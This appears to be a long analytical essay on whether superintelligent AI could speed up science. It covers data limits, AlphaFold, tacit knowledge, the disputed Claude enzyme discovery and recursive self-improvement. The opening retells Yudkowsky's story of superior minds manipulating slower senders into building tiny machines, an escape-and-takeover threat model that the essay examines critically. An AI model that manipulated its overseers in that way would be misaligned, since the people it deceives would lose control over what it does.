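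### An apple and a webcam

In the story, people live on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to brighten and dim, one star a second, and people realize the changes form a binary message. It stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. Scientists study it for ten years before a second message arrives, and for another ten before the third. By then they have worked out much of the physics of another universe, whose inhabitants are sending pictures of it. People eventually read the physics papers of the senders, who turn out to be slow-witted, and solve their version of protein folding. They then trick one of the senders into mixing some vials, whose contents grow into tiny machines, three days after the first message began in the senders' time.

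Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of what he observed. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

The story isn't evidence, because its author chose a universe whose physics people could infer. Even in the story, the later pictures add almost nothing to what people know. People also learn a great deal from the other universe's physics papers, so they still depend on someone's experiments.

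The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the webcam wouldn't reveal even Newton's theory of gravity. Newton's theory predicts that the apple falls with constant acceleration, but it would look the same if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship. Two apples falling side by side would seem to count against Newton, because they don't visibly attract each other. Gravity between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart moves each one about a nanometre in ten seconds, and a light breeze pushes them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a specially built balance to measure this force.

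One reader objected that general relativity predicts almost the same fall as Newton's theory, so the fall is no reason to prefer Newton's. A superintelligence might find relativity simpler, since its equations are short, though very hard to solve. Yudkowsky claims only that relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps behind Newton's theory. Having the right hypothesis among the candidates helps a researcher decide what to measure next, but nobody can build on it until a measurement has distinguished it from the others.

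### What no reasoner can get from data

Bayes' rule states how far data *D* should change the odds between two hypotheses:

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The last fraction is the odds before anyone sees the data, and the middle one compares how well the two hypotheses predict the data. If they predict it equally well, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however intelligent the reasoner is. Yudkowsky accepts this, but he thinks data that looks useless to people often contains weak evidence about the answer.

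The number of tests needed also has a minimum. Suppose that a million hypotheses are equally likely and that each test gives a yes or a no. Nineteen tests can produce only 524,288 different sets of results, too few to give each hypothesis its own. Twenty can produce 1,048,576. A lucky researcher might finish sooner, but no method is guaranteed to find the right hypothesis in fewer than 20 tests.

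Researchers need far more tests if they choose them badly. A yes-or-no test provides at most one bit of information on average, but only about 0.04 bits if researchers are already 99.6% sure of the result. They would need about 500 such tests. Choosing tests well could reduce that number to about 20, but no lower.

| Kind of test | Bits per test | Tests needed for a million hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
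| Yes or no, with the result 99.6% predictable | 0.04 | about 500 |
| Yes or no, evenly balanced but wrong one time in ten | 0.53 | about 38 |
| Yes or no, evenly balanced and reliable | 1 | 20 |
| Measurement with 1,000 equally likely results | 10 | 2 |

The last row shows that the limit of 20 applies only to yes-or-no tests. A telescope image or a genome sequence contains millions of bits, so raw information is rarely scarce in physics and genetics, although most of it may be irrelevant to the question. A clinical trial is closer to the second row, because it takes years and often produces only one unreliable yes or no.

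The limit also assumes that nobody can shorten the list of hypotheses beforehand. If existing data rule out all but a thousand of the million, ten tests are enough. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest here, because a more intelligent researcher might find reasons to rule out hypotheses that others had kept.

### Cheaper, faster and combined tests

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the subject in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, written to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that even very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results.

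But they argue that intelligence can shorten much of the waiting. A clever researcher might notice that old observations already answer the question, or replace a slow test with a quick one. Many quick but unreliable tests run at once could be as good as one slow, reliable test. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory one by one, a researcher might order a single bacterium with the genes to make them all. If ten plausible theories remain, an engineer could sometimes build a device that works whichever is true. For example, they say the first GPS satellites carried clock settings both with and without a correction for relativity.

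Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers confirmed that the sun's gravity bends starlight as Einstein had predicted. They say that this test took eight years but held up no real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. They are counting from 1911, when Einstein first estimated the bending and got half the correct value. He corrected the estimate in 1915 by completing the theory, and he needed no new measurement of starlight to do it, which if anything supports their argument. But astronomers had needed generations of careful observation to find the oddity in Mercury's orbit, which amounts to about a hundredth of a degree per century.

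Running tests at the same time can save time without changing the number of tests. Suppose that exactly one of a million compounds kills a certain bacterium. A laboratory could number the compounds in binary, using 20 digits, and mix 20 pools. The first pool would contain every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. A pool would kill the bacterium only if the effective compound's number had a 1 in that position, so the 20 results together would identify the compound. If each test takes three months, testing the pools one after another takes five years, while testing them all at once takes three months. The laboratory runs 20 tests either way, whereas running a chain of ten dependent experiments at once, with every possible follow-up, took 1,023.

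In practice, half a million compounds in one tube would dilute one another or react, so pools have to be much smaller. The results also become ambiguous if several compounds work.

Testing several variables at once can also reduce the number of experiments. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) calculate how many experiments it takes to find out which of *N* variables cause which others. An experimenter who randomizes at most one variable at a time may need *N* − 1 experiments, but one who can randomize any number at once needs at most log₂*N* + 1. With 1,024 variables, this reduces 1,023 experiments to 11. Even if the equipment can randomize only 16 variables at a time, their formula gives 191.

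These savings come from better design alone, so any sufficiently clever experimenter could achieve them. However, Eberhardt and colleagues assume no feedback loops or hidden variables, and living cells have many of both. Each experiment also needs enough samples for reliable results.

The Human Genome Project, which Yudkowsky and Soares also cite, finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment. They sped up a slow step by measuring the genome faster, not by deducing it.

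### The best possible learner

Solomonoff induction, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s, is a precise account of how much an ideal reasoner could learn from data. The reasoner treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where its observations come from. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight, and simpler explanations start with more. The reasoner discards each program whose output disagrees with its observations, and predicts what comes next by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

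If a program 1,000 bits long generates everything the learner sees, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if it watches forever. Each time the vote is wrong, the programs that predicted wrongly held at least half of the total weight, and the learner discards them. The total starts at 1 or less and can never fall below the true program's own weight of 2^(−1000), so it can halve at most 1,000 times. More generally, according to Genewein and colleagues, no method makes fewer mistakes on average across all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more.

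But the true program has to include particular facts as well as the laws of physics. The laws might fit into a short program, but a video of a dog also depends on the dog's genes and history, which the laws don't specify. An ideal learner might find the laws quickly and still need data on a large number of dogs.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without producing their next output. To combine the programs' predictions correctly, the learner would have to know which ones do this, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. Approximations exist and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

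The length of a program also depends on the programming language. With enough data this hardly matters, because the evidence outweighs any initial advantage the language gives to one hypothesis. With three frames of video, the choice of language could determine whether Newton's theory or Einstein's ranks higher, so even appealing to the ideal learner doesn't settle the argument about the apple.

### What AlphaFold worked out

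The best real test of these ideas is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and biologists had been trying to predict the folded shape from the sequence for more than 50 years. In principle, the laws of physics determine that shape. But Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that simulating the forces took too much computing even for medium-sized proteins, and that the models of those forces weren't accurate enough.

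According to *Starting at Go*, by around 2010 researchers had begun to look for clues in evolution instead. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often does harm unless the other changes too, so the two tend to vary together across related species. Biologists had collected gene sequences for other purposes, and those sequences contained information about protein shape that nobody had fully used.

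In 2020 AlphaFold entered CASP14, a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry. Other teams could use the same public databases, so most of the difference probably came from better inference, although DeepMind's computing power may have contributed.

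DeepMind also found a way to get more from the measurements it had. It used an early version of AlphaFold to predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new version on these and the measured structures. The new version was considerably more accurate.

AlphaFold therefore supports Yudkowsky's view that people leave much of the information in their data unused. But it relied on an enormous amount of measured data. Laboratories had determined the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, each taking months to years. At six months each, that is 50,000 years of work. AlphaFold also drew on databases with more than two billion protein sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. Without two of the largest sequence databases, its average score at CASP14 dropped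 by 6.1 points out of 100.

A more intelligent system might have needed fewer protein structures, but it could hardly have done the same work in 1980, when biologists had determined few structures and sequences.

Once the data were in place, AlphaFold predicted far more protein structures than had been measured. Only 35% of human proteins had even a partly measured structure, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. AlphaFold can predict the shape of a medium-sized protein in about a minute, and its public database now offers over 200 million predictions, as *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction* reports.

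It is less clear what AlphaFold learned. It did well on proteins with no close relative in its training data, so it can't simply be looking up answers. But some proteins switch between two shapes, and *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) cites research attributing some of AlphaFold's successes with these proteins to memorized structures. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) examines a similar question about newer systems, which predict how a protein and another molecule fit together. If these systems have memorized examples instead of learning the underlying physics, they will be least reliable on new kinds of molecule, where researchers most need a substitute for experiments.

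Artificial training data may help where measurements are scarce. *Pearl* (2025) describes a system that predicts how drug-like molecules sit in proteins, and reports that its accuracy improved with large amounts of such data. The system placed the molecule correctly in about 85% of cases on two standard tests. These are the developers' own results, and they still needed measured structures to check the predictions.

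### Simulation from known laws

Physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter, so in principle a computer could calculate the result of almost any chemical or biological experiment, but an exact calculation can require an impractical amount of computing. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, for example, have 28 electrons between them. Each electron can affect all the others, so an exact description has to cover every combination of their positions. With only ten possible positions along each of three dimensions, that description would need 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

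Each additional electron multiplies the total by 1,000. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues expect, this method could handle one more electron every three years.

Physicists instead use approximations to predict properties such as a material's band gap, the range of energies its electrons cannot have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and the light a solar cell absorbs. A common quick method often gets it wrong by a factor of two. A much better method has still missed the measured value for diamond by about 8%, and its computing time rises with the fourth power of the number of electrons. If a calculation for 100 electrons takes 100 minutes, one for 1,000 takes about two years and one for 10,000 takes about 19,000 years.

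A superintelligence could presumably find better approximations. AlphaFold, a neural network, is a reason to expect some, because it got around the hard calculation in protein folding that physicists had struggled with for decades. A simulation also doesn't have to be perfect, just as a chess program can beat every human without playing perfectly. And a problem that is intractable in general may be easy for the particular material an engineer cares about.

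AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures instead of calculating structures from physics. Many networks in materials science are trained on the output of an approximate method, so they also learn that method's errors. No one has shown how much the approximations could improve, so the evidence doesn't support confident claims either way.

Simulation is already valuable for screening candidate materials, where small errors do little harm because the laboratory checks the survivors.

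Better computing would not remove two other limits. Nobody can predict the exact behaviour of a real block of silicon without measuring its impurities. And a simulation cannot test the laws that its programmers built into it. Smidt (2026) calls simulation structured guesswork about what might happen under given laws and warns that simulations are not "truth machines". Particle physicists calculate what a collision should produce so that they can compare it with what the collider records, as 4gravitons' *Getting It Right vs Getting It Done* (2024) explains. They need the collider's data to discover any disagreement, which may require a new theory.

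### Where the answers may already be in the data

The fields with the most unused information are probably those where instruments have collected far more data than anyone has analysed, and where researchers can easily check a guess. Genetics is the clearest case, with billions of sequences in public databases. These may well contain other natural tools as useful as CRISPR that nobody has noticed. Astronomers knew of the oddity in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century before Einstein explained it. In fields like these, AGI could produce a burst of discoveries without waiting for new measurements.

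Particle physics is in the opposite position, since its rival theories make the same predictions about nearly everything that existing accelerators can measure. Much of cell biology has a similar problem despite its huge datasets. Amodei recalls from his own work on measuring proteins that the data often did not show which kind of cell a protein came from, or which part of the cell. If a drug doubles the total amount of some protein in a tissue sample, every cell may be making twice as much, or a few cells may be making a hundred times as much. Both would produce the same total, so no amount of reasoning about it could show which is true, though an instrument that measures one cell at a time could.

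A more intelligent system would still help in such fields by working out which measurement would settle the question and designing a cheaper instrument to make it. Progress would then depend on how quickly laboratories could collect the data. Sequencing another million genomes mostly takes money, but no database contains the effects of taking a new drug for twenty years, because nobody has taken it for that long.

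## Domain knowledge that is not written down

People already know some of what the databases lack. A technician can see that a flask of cells is unhealthy, a supplier knows that this month's batch of an ingredient is poor, and staff at a drug company remember which compounds failed. AI systems learn mostly from public text and data, which contain little of this knowledge. Frey's second objection to the idea of a "last invention" is that so much useful knowledge is missing from these sources. If AGI had to collect it slowly, innovation would speed up less than the size of the AI workforce suggests.

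### Skills that people cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). For example, people can pick out a friend's face among thousands but can't explain how.

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve brings the bicycle upright. The radius of the curve that balances a given lean is roughly

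$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\theta}$$

where *v* is the speed, θ is the angle of lean and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At five metres a second and a lean of five degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres. Cyclists follow this rule without ever having heard of it, and memorising it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

These examples show that people cannot learn some skills from words alone, but a machine may not need a verbal explanation to learn them. Engineers got software to recognise faces by training it on huge numbers of photographs, without anyone having to explain how people do it. An AI system could similarly learn laboratory skills from instrument readings and videos of experts, or by practising with robots if they become dexterous enough.

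The main difficulty is making the recordings. People already take photographs of faces for other reasons, but few laboratories film their technicians, and a film doesn't capture how a tissue feels under the scalpel. Learning through practice uses up materials and can go no faster than the cells grow.

DeBardeleben adds that scientists learn what deserves a second look through long experience with instruments, failed runs and imperfect data. They can't learn this from an archive of only successful results. He also warns that junior scientists will lose this training if AI agents take over their routine work and laboratories don't find another way to provide it. Some expertise could therefore disappear before anyone records it.

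### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far written advice can replace training. In the study, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, were given eight weeks in a real laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Everyone received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in biology. They had to work out for themselves which materials they needed and how the equipment worked.

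The core sequence consisted of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

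After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks, including two simpler ones outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. They put the chance of some benefit at about 86%, based on their model. People with AI help also tended to get further before they failed, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

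A lack of tacit skill doesn't fully explain the failures. Growing cells requires clean technique and the ability to judge whether the cells are healthy, so the researchers had expected novices to find it hard. Yet 55% succeeded with only the internet and 69% with AI help. Novices did much worse at assembling DNA, partly because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and ingredients. These were errors of explicit knowledge, so better models could correct them without learning any manual skill.

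Still, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which suggests that watching someone do a task conveys something that written advice leaves out. In mid-2025, written advice from AI models gave novices at most a modest advantage and rarely made them competent in eight weeks. We can't tell from the trial what later models could do, especially with trained biologists who would notice bad advice. The trial also tested how well people learn from AI, so it is little evidence of how quickly a robot could learn the same work from its own sensors.

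### Facts that change from place to place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek described a different gap. He argued that much valuable knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by knowing which cargo ships would otherwise sail empty or half full. A planning office could not gather all such facts, because they are scattered among millions of people and keep changing. Hayek thought that prices communicate much of the information people need. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

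Some unwritten knowledge in research consists of facts that can change, such as which incubator runs slightly warm or which hospital can recruit patients this spring. People can easily put these facts into words, and an AI system could learn them by asking, reading sensors or working in the laboratory, but it would have to keep checking them. Keeping up with a fact that changes every week would take about 520 inquiries per decade, compared with one for a fact that stays true for ten years.

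People may also have good reasons not to answer. Hayek's shipper would lose his living if everyone knew about the empty ships. And some answers don't exist until somebody has to make a choice. For example, patients may not know whether they would put up with a daily injection until a doctor offers them one.

The founder of Mithril Medicine, a one-person biotechnology company, used Anthropic's model Claude to coordinate experiments at 11 outside laboratories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026). Claude summarised a 341-page production report in under eight minutes. But it also made errors, and at least three reached the laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent. One email asked for too little material in each tube, and somebody corrected it before filling began. Two errors in production data went unnoticed for more than four days. Anthropic has since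 bought the company.

### Records that their owners keep private

Private records are the easiest kind of missing knowledge for an AI system to learn, if their owners give it access. Companies keep their manufacturing methods and failed experiments secret, hospitals protect patients' records, and governments classify weapons data. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that the American nuclear weapons laboratories hold records that nobody could assemble elsewhere. These include measurements from the more than one thousand nuclear tests that the United States carried out before it stopped testing in 1992.

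AI can read written records quickly. Qazinform's *Anthropic reports early progress in using Claude to accelerate drug development* describes a Claude-based system that reviewed 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents at the biotechnology company Enveda. The system found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and flagged seven more, in less than three hours instead of more than 25. These are Anthropic's own figures.

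The larger obstacles are the price of access and the conditions attached to it. A company might let an AI system read its files but forbid the developer to train a general model on them, and the knowledge would then stay inside that company. DeBardeleben notes that a large archive with poor labels can be less useful than a small one whose origins are clear, so even with access, the AI system may still have to ask the people who ran the experiments.

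An outsider can sometimes recreate secret data by repeating the work. If five companies have each privately discovered that a compound is toxic, a sixth can find out too, but it has to pay for the experiment and wait for the result.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the discovery of an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and chose 20 of these enzymes to examine further. One agent noticed a series of short repeated sequences next to the gene for an unusual enzyme, an arrangement resembling CRISPR. Anthropic said that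 its scientists had given "only high-level direction", although people did all the laboratory work.

Nobody yet knows what the CRISPR-like system does. One outside geneticist told Scripps News that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing (*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had also been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says his group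 had analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents used.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It had already acknowledged that previous studies had identified the enzyme itself, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes. It claimed that the new part was recognizing the wider system, including the repeats and an additional protein.

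Mestre admits that he cannot prove Claude used his work. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says it is more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew about the sequences and steered the agents towards them.

If Anthropic's account is right, the agents did not need the Copenhagen group's unpublished knowledge, because public data contained the clue and they found it in less than a day. If Claude had learned from Mestre's drafts, the case would instead show how valuable private knowledge is. If Anthropic's scientists steered the search, people supplied the judgement about where to look. Comparing 21 hours with four years would exaggerate the gain in speed, since Anthropic itself says an expert could do this kind of search in weeks or months.

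Researchers could test whether the discovery depended on unpublished expertise by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first told Claude about the enzymes, using instructions written by outsiders. Without such a test, the discovery is weak evidence that AI can do without that expertise.

The dispute also shows that money may not be enough to acquire private knowledge. Mestre is moving his work to open-source models and has urged other scientists to think twice before using proprietary ones. If many follow him, AI developers will lose access to unpublished research even if Anthropic did nothing wrong.

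### The "bitter lesson"

AI may not need human expertise. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems, but that more general methods using much more computing power had overtaken these systems. For example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) began with only the rules and none of the intuition that players had built up over centuries. After playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best human players.

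Albergotti applies the lesson to biology, arguing that we still don't understand much of the human body and that future treatments will come from finding patterns in vast amounts of data instead of from elegant hypotheses. Some recent work fits this description. Qazinform reports that Claude generated about 35,000 antibody designs in a month for a possible food allergy treatment. In early tests, 20 could detach the antibody involved in allergic reactions from immune cells, and three of these appeared to outperform a standard drug. But Claude learned from a huge amount of human writing, so its success doesn't show that human knowledge is unnecessary.

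Go is also an unusually easy case, because a computer can play games at almost no cost and can always determine who won. The automated laboratory that worked with GPT-5 took six months to test 29,527 mixtures. At that pace, 4.9 million tests would take 83 years. A hundred such laboratories could finish in ten months, so money could solve this problem when the experiments are quick.

Sutton's argument is about how to use data and computing power, but the right data may not exist. AI systems could create some of those data as they work. If a fault spoils one experiment in 2,000, a technician who runs 200 experiments a year will see it about once a decade. An AI system that runs 200 a year in each of a thousand laboratories will see it about 100 times a year, and its developer could pass what it learns to every copy. Such a system might eventually judge odd results better than any human expert.

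The need for tacit skill would then delay an acceleration of research more than it would limit the eventual speed, because only one copy would have to learn each skill. Local facts would still have to be learned at each site, since knowing that an incubator in Leeds runs warm is no help in Osaka. For copies to share what they learn, laboratories would also have to let the developer learn from their work. Anthropic's defence against Mestre was that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations. A promise not to train on a laboratory's conversations protects its secrets by preventing the copies from pooling what they learn there.

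## Whether AI can speed up its own improvement

A company that uses AI to improve AI avoids several obstacles that slow chemists and doctors. It already owns the code, the records of failed experiments and the computers that run the experiments, and it doesn't have to wait for anything to grow. AI research might therefore speed up earlier than most fields. Its results would also improve the AI systems that do the research, which could then find the next improvement sooner. People call this feedback recursive self-improvement.

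The strongest claims about the rate of innovation depend on AI speeding up its own improvement. Ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to keep rising to keep progress fast. With a fixed supply of chips, it can keep rising only if AI systems need less and less computing power to run or keep getting better at research. Good's intelligence explosion requires this feedback. So does the aggressive version of the forecast that AI will bring a century of progress in a decade, in which the AI workforce keeps growing 25-fold a year.

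### When progress accelerates and when it fizzles out

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, gave an example in a talk at Anthropic in 2023. One AI system takes three months to write three research papers, and their results double the number of copies that the same chips can run. Two copies then work on the next doubling, which takes them two months if it requires four papers and four months if it requires eight.

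Suppose that every later doubling gets harder in the same proportion.

| Doubling | Papers needed (accelerating case) | Months | Papers needed (fizzling case) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2nd | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3rd | 5.3 | 1.3 | 21.3 | 5.3 |
| 4th | 7.1 | 0.9 | 56.9 | 7.1 |
| All of the first ten | | 8.8 | | 151 |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. They take less than nine months in the accelerating case and more than twelve years in the other. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, so progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one before.

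Researchers usually state this condition in terms of cumulative effort, meaning all the research done so far. On fixed hardware, progress accelerates if each doubling of cumulative effort yields more than one doubling of AI efficiency. Once the process is well under way, each doubling of effort yields about 2.4 doublings of efficiency in the accelerating case and 0.7 in the fizzling one.

The earlier formula for the growth of technology leads to the same condition. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, *A*, and the growth rate becomes

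$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \text{constant}\times A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth speeds up if λ, which is at most 1, is greater than β. Bloom and colleagues found a β above 3 for the whole American economy and 0.2 for Moore's law. Growth would taper off in a field with the first value but could accelerate in a field with the second.

No real process could follow the accelerating case for long, since it would reach infinite efficiency within nine months.

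### How close AI research is to the threshold

In his talk, Davidson cited an analysis of image-recognition software in which the second doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the first. This result is just above the threshold, though the data were very noisy.

Later estimates are also close to 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central figures of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Its own estimate of 1.07 comes from comparing the efficiency of running AI models, which has improved about 2.5-fold a year, with the staff of leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so AI could be on either side of the threshold.

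Tadepalli adds the condition that AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, because a huge number of cheap copies would achieve little if people still had to do some of the essential tasks. He estimates the speed of this takeover from the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. In his model, each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do, so a human share of 50% would fall to 20% and then to 8%. On this measure, AI is advancing at more than three times the required rate. But he treats length as the only thing that makes a task difficult, and choosing a research direction may take an hour yet be harder to automate than a week of programming.

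Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the inputs span only the published evidence. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove almost half of the uncertainty. He leaves out researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, which many sceptics consider the main obstacle.

### Computing power for experiments

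AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it. If a million artificial researchers share the chips that a thousand people used before, each can run very few experiments. In Jones's model of bottlenecks, a negative θ limits the speed-up, however many researchers there are. If labour and computing power matter equally, the limit is 2 raised to the power 1/|θ|. Estimates from US manufacturing put θ at about −0.4, which would make AI research at most six times as fast.

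*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, Forethought, 2025) gives several reasons why such estimates may not apply to AI. The estimates come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They count extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. They also tend to be closer to zero when economists measure over longer periods, perhaps because firms learn to organise production around whatever is plentiful. AI systems that think quickly might reorganise their research within weeks.

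Better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. Davidson argues that progress does not depend only on experiments near the size of the largest models. Over the past ten years, the largest models have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so companies have been able to run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms have kept improving. Researchers can also save computing power by catching bugs before an experiment starts or stopping it once the answer is clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need no large experiments.

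Davidson concludes that θ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a thousand times as much research labour would make research 10 to 32 times as fast, and 100,000 times as much would make it 20 to 316 times as fast, so computing power would start to matter a great deal only in the later stages. He gives a 10–40% chance of a software-driven explosion, which he defines as a gain equivalent to 100,000 times as much training compute in under a year, without extra hardware. His lower limit for θ rests partly on his intuition, after talking to AI researchers, that it is implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold.

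Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers. They used 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how the companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages. An elasticity above 1 would mean that abundant research labour can make up for scarce computing, while one below 1 would mean that scarce computing limits progress even when research labour is abundant.

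The study produced two contradictory estimates of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The estimate was 2.58 when computing power was counted directly, and −0.10 when it was counted as the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in the study's model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

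The two estimates differ because the largest models grew so quickly. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, and a company buys 100 times as much computing per researcher. The elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers is then 2, so the company seems very willing to substitute computing for people. But if its largest model has also grown 100-fold, each full-sized experiment now costs ten times as much, and the company is still buying the same number per researcher. The elasticity between experiments and researchers is therefore zero, and the company seems unable to substitute experiments for people.

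The lower estimate is less reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the balance between research and training, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption practically fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs in 2024.

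Cunningham and colleagues also describe stronger evidence that computing power could limit progress early. Many past improvements in algorithms helped large models more than small ones, so the gains might stop if companies stopped building larger models. But companies may have found this kind of improvement only because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. Nobody has tested whether that explains the pattern.

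Training also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model of the loop, because a better algorithm helps with the next round of research only after a company has deployed it. In his talk, Davidson suggested that companies could shorten training when algorithms are improving very quickly. If algorithms had become 10,000 times as efficient, a company could train its next model for one month instead of three and still keep a gain of about 3,300-fold.

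### Data

Better algorithms may not help much without better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data, such as training sets with the poor text filtered out. A company can filter out poor text only once, but it can keep writing new exercises for its models to practise on, and AI can help write them.

AI can speed up its own improvement most readily in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder in tasks such as negotiating a contract, where nobody may know for years whether the result was good. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. A shortage of data might cause broad capabilities to fall behind while narrow ones accelerate.

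### Telling improvements from mistakes

An AI company also has to know whether a proposed change makes its models better. To test a change meant to make a model run faster, it can time the model. But a new model design may work well in a small test and fail in a large one, so the company may have to train a large model to find out.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which could produce a spurt of progress that then stalls. For example, if code uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, improvements can at most double its speed.

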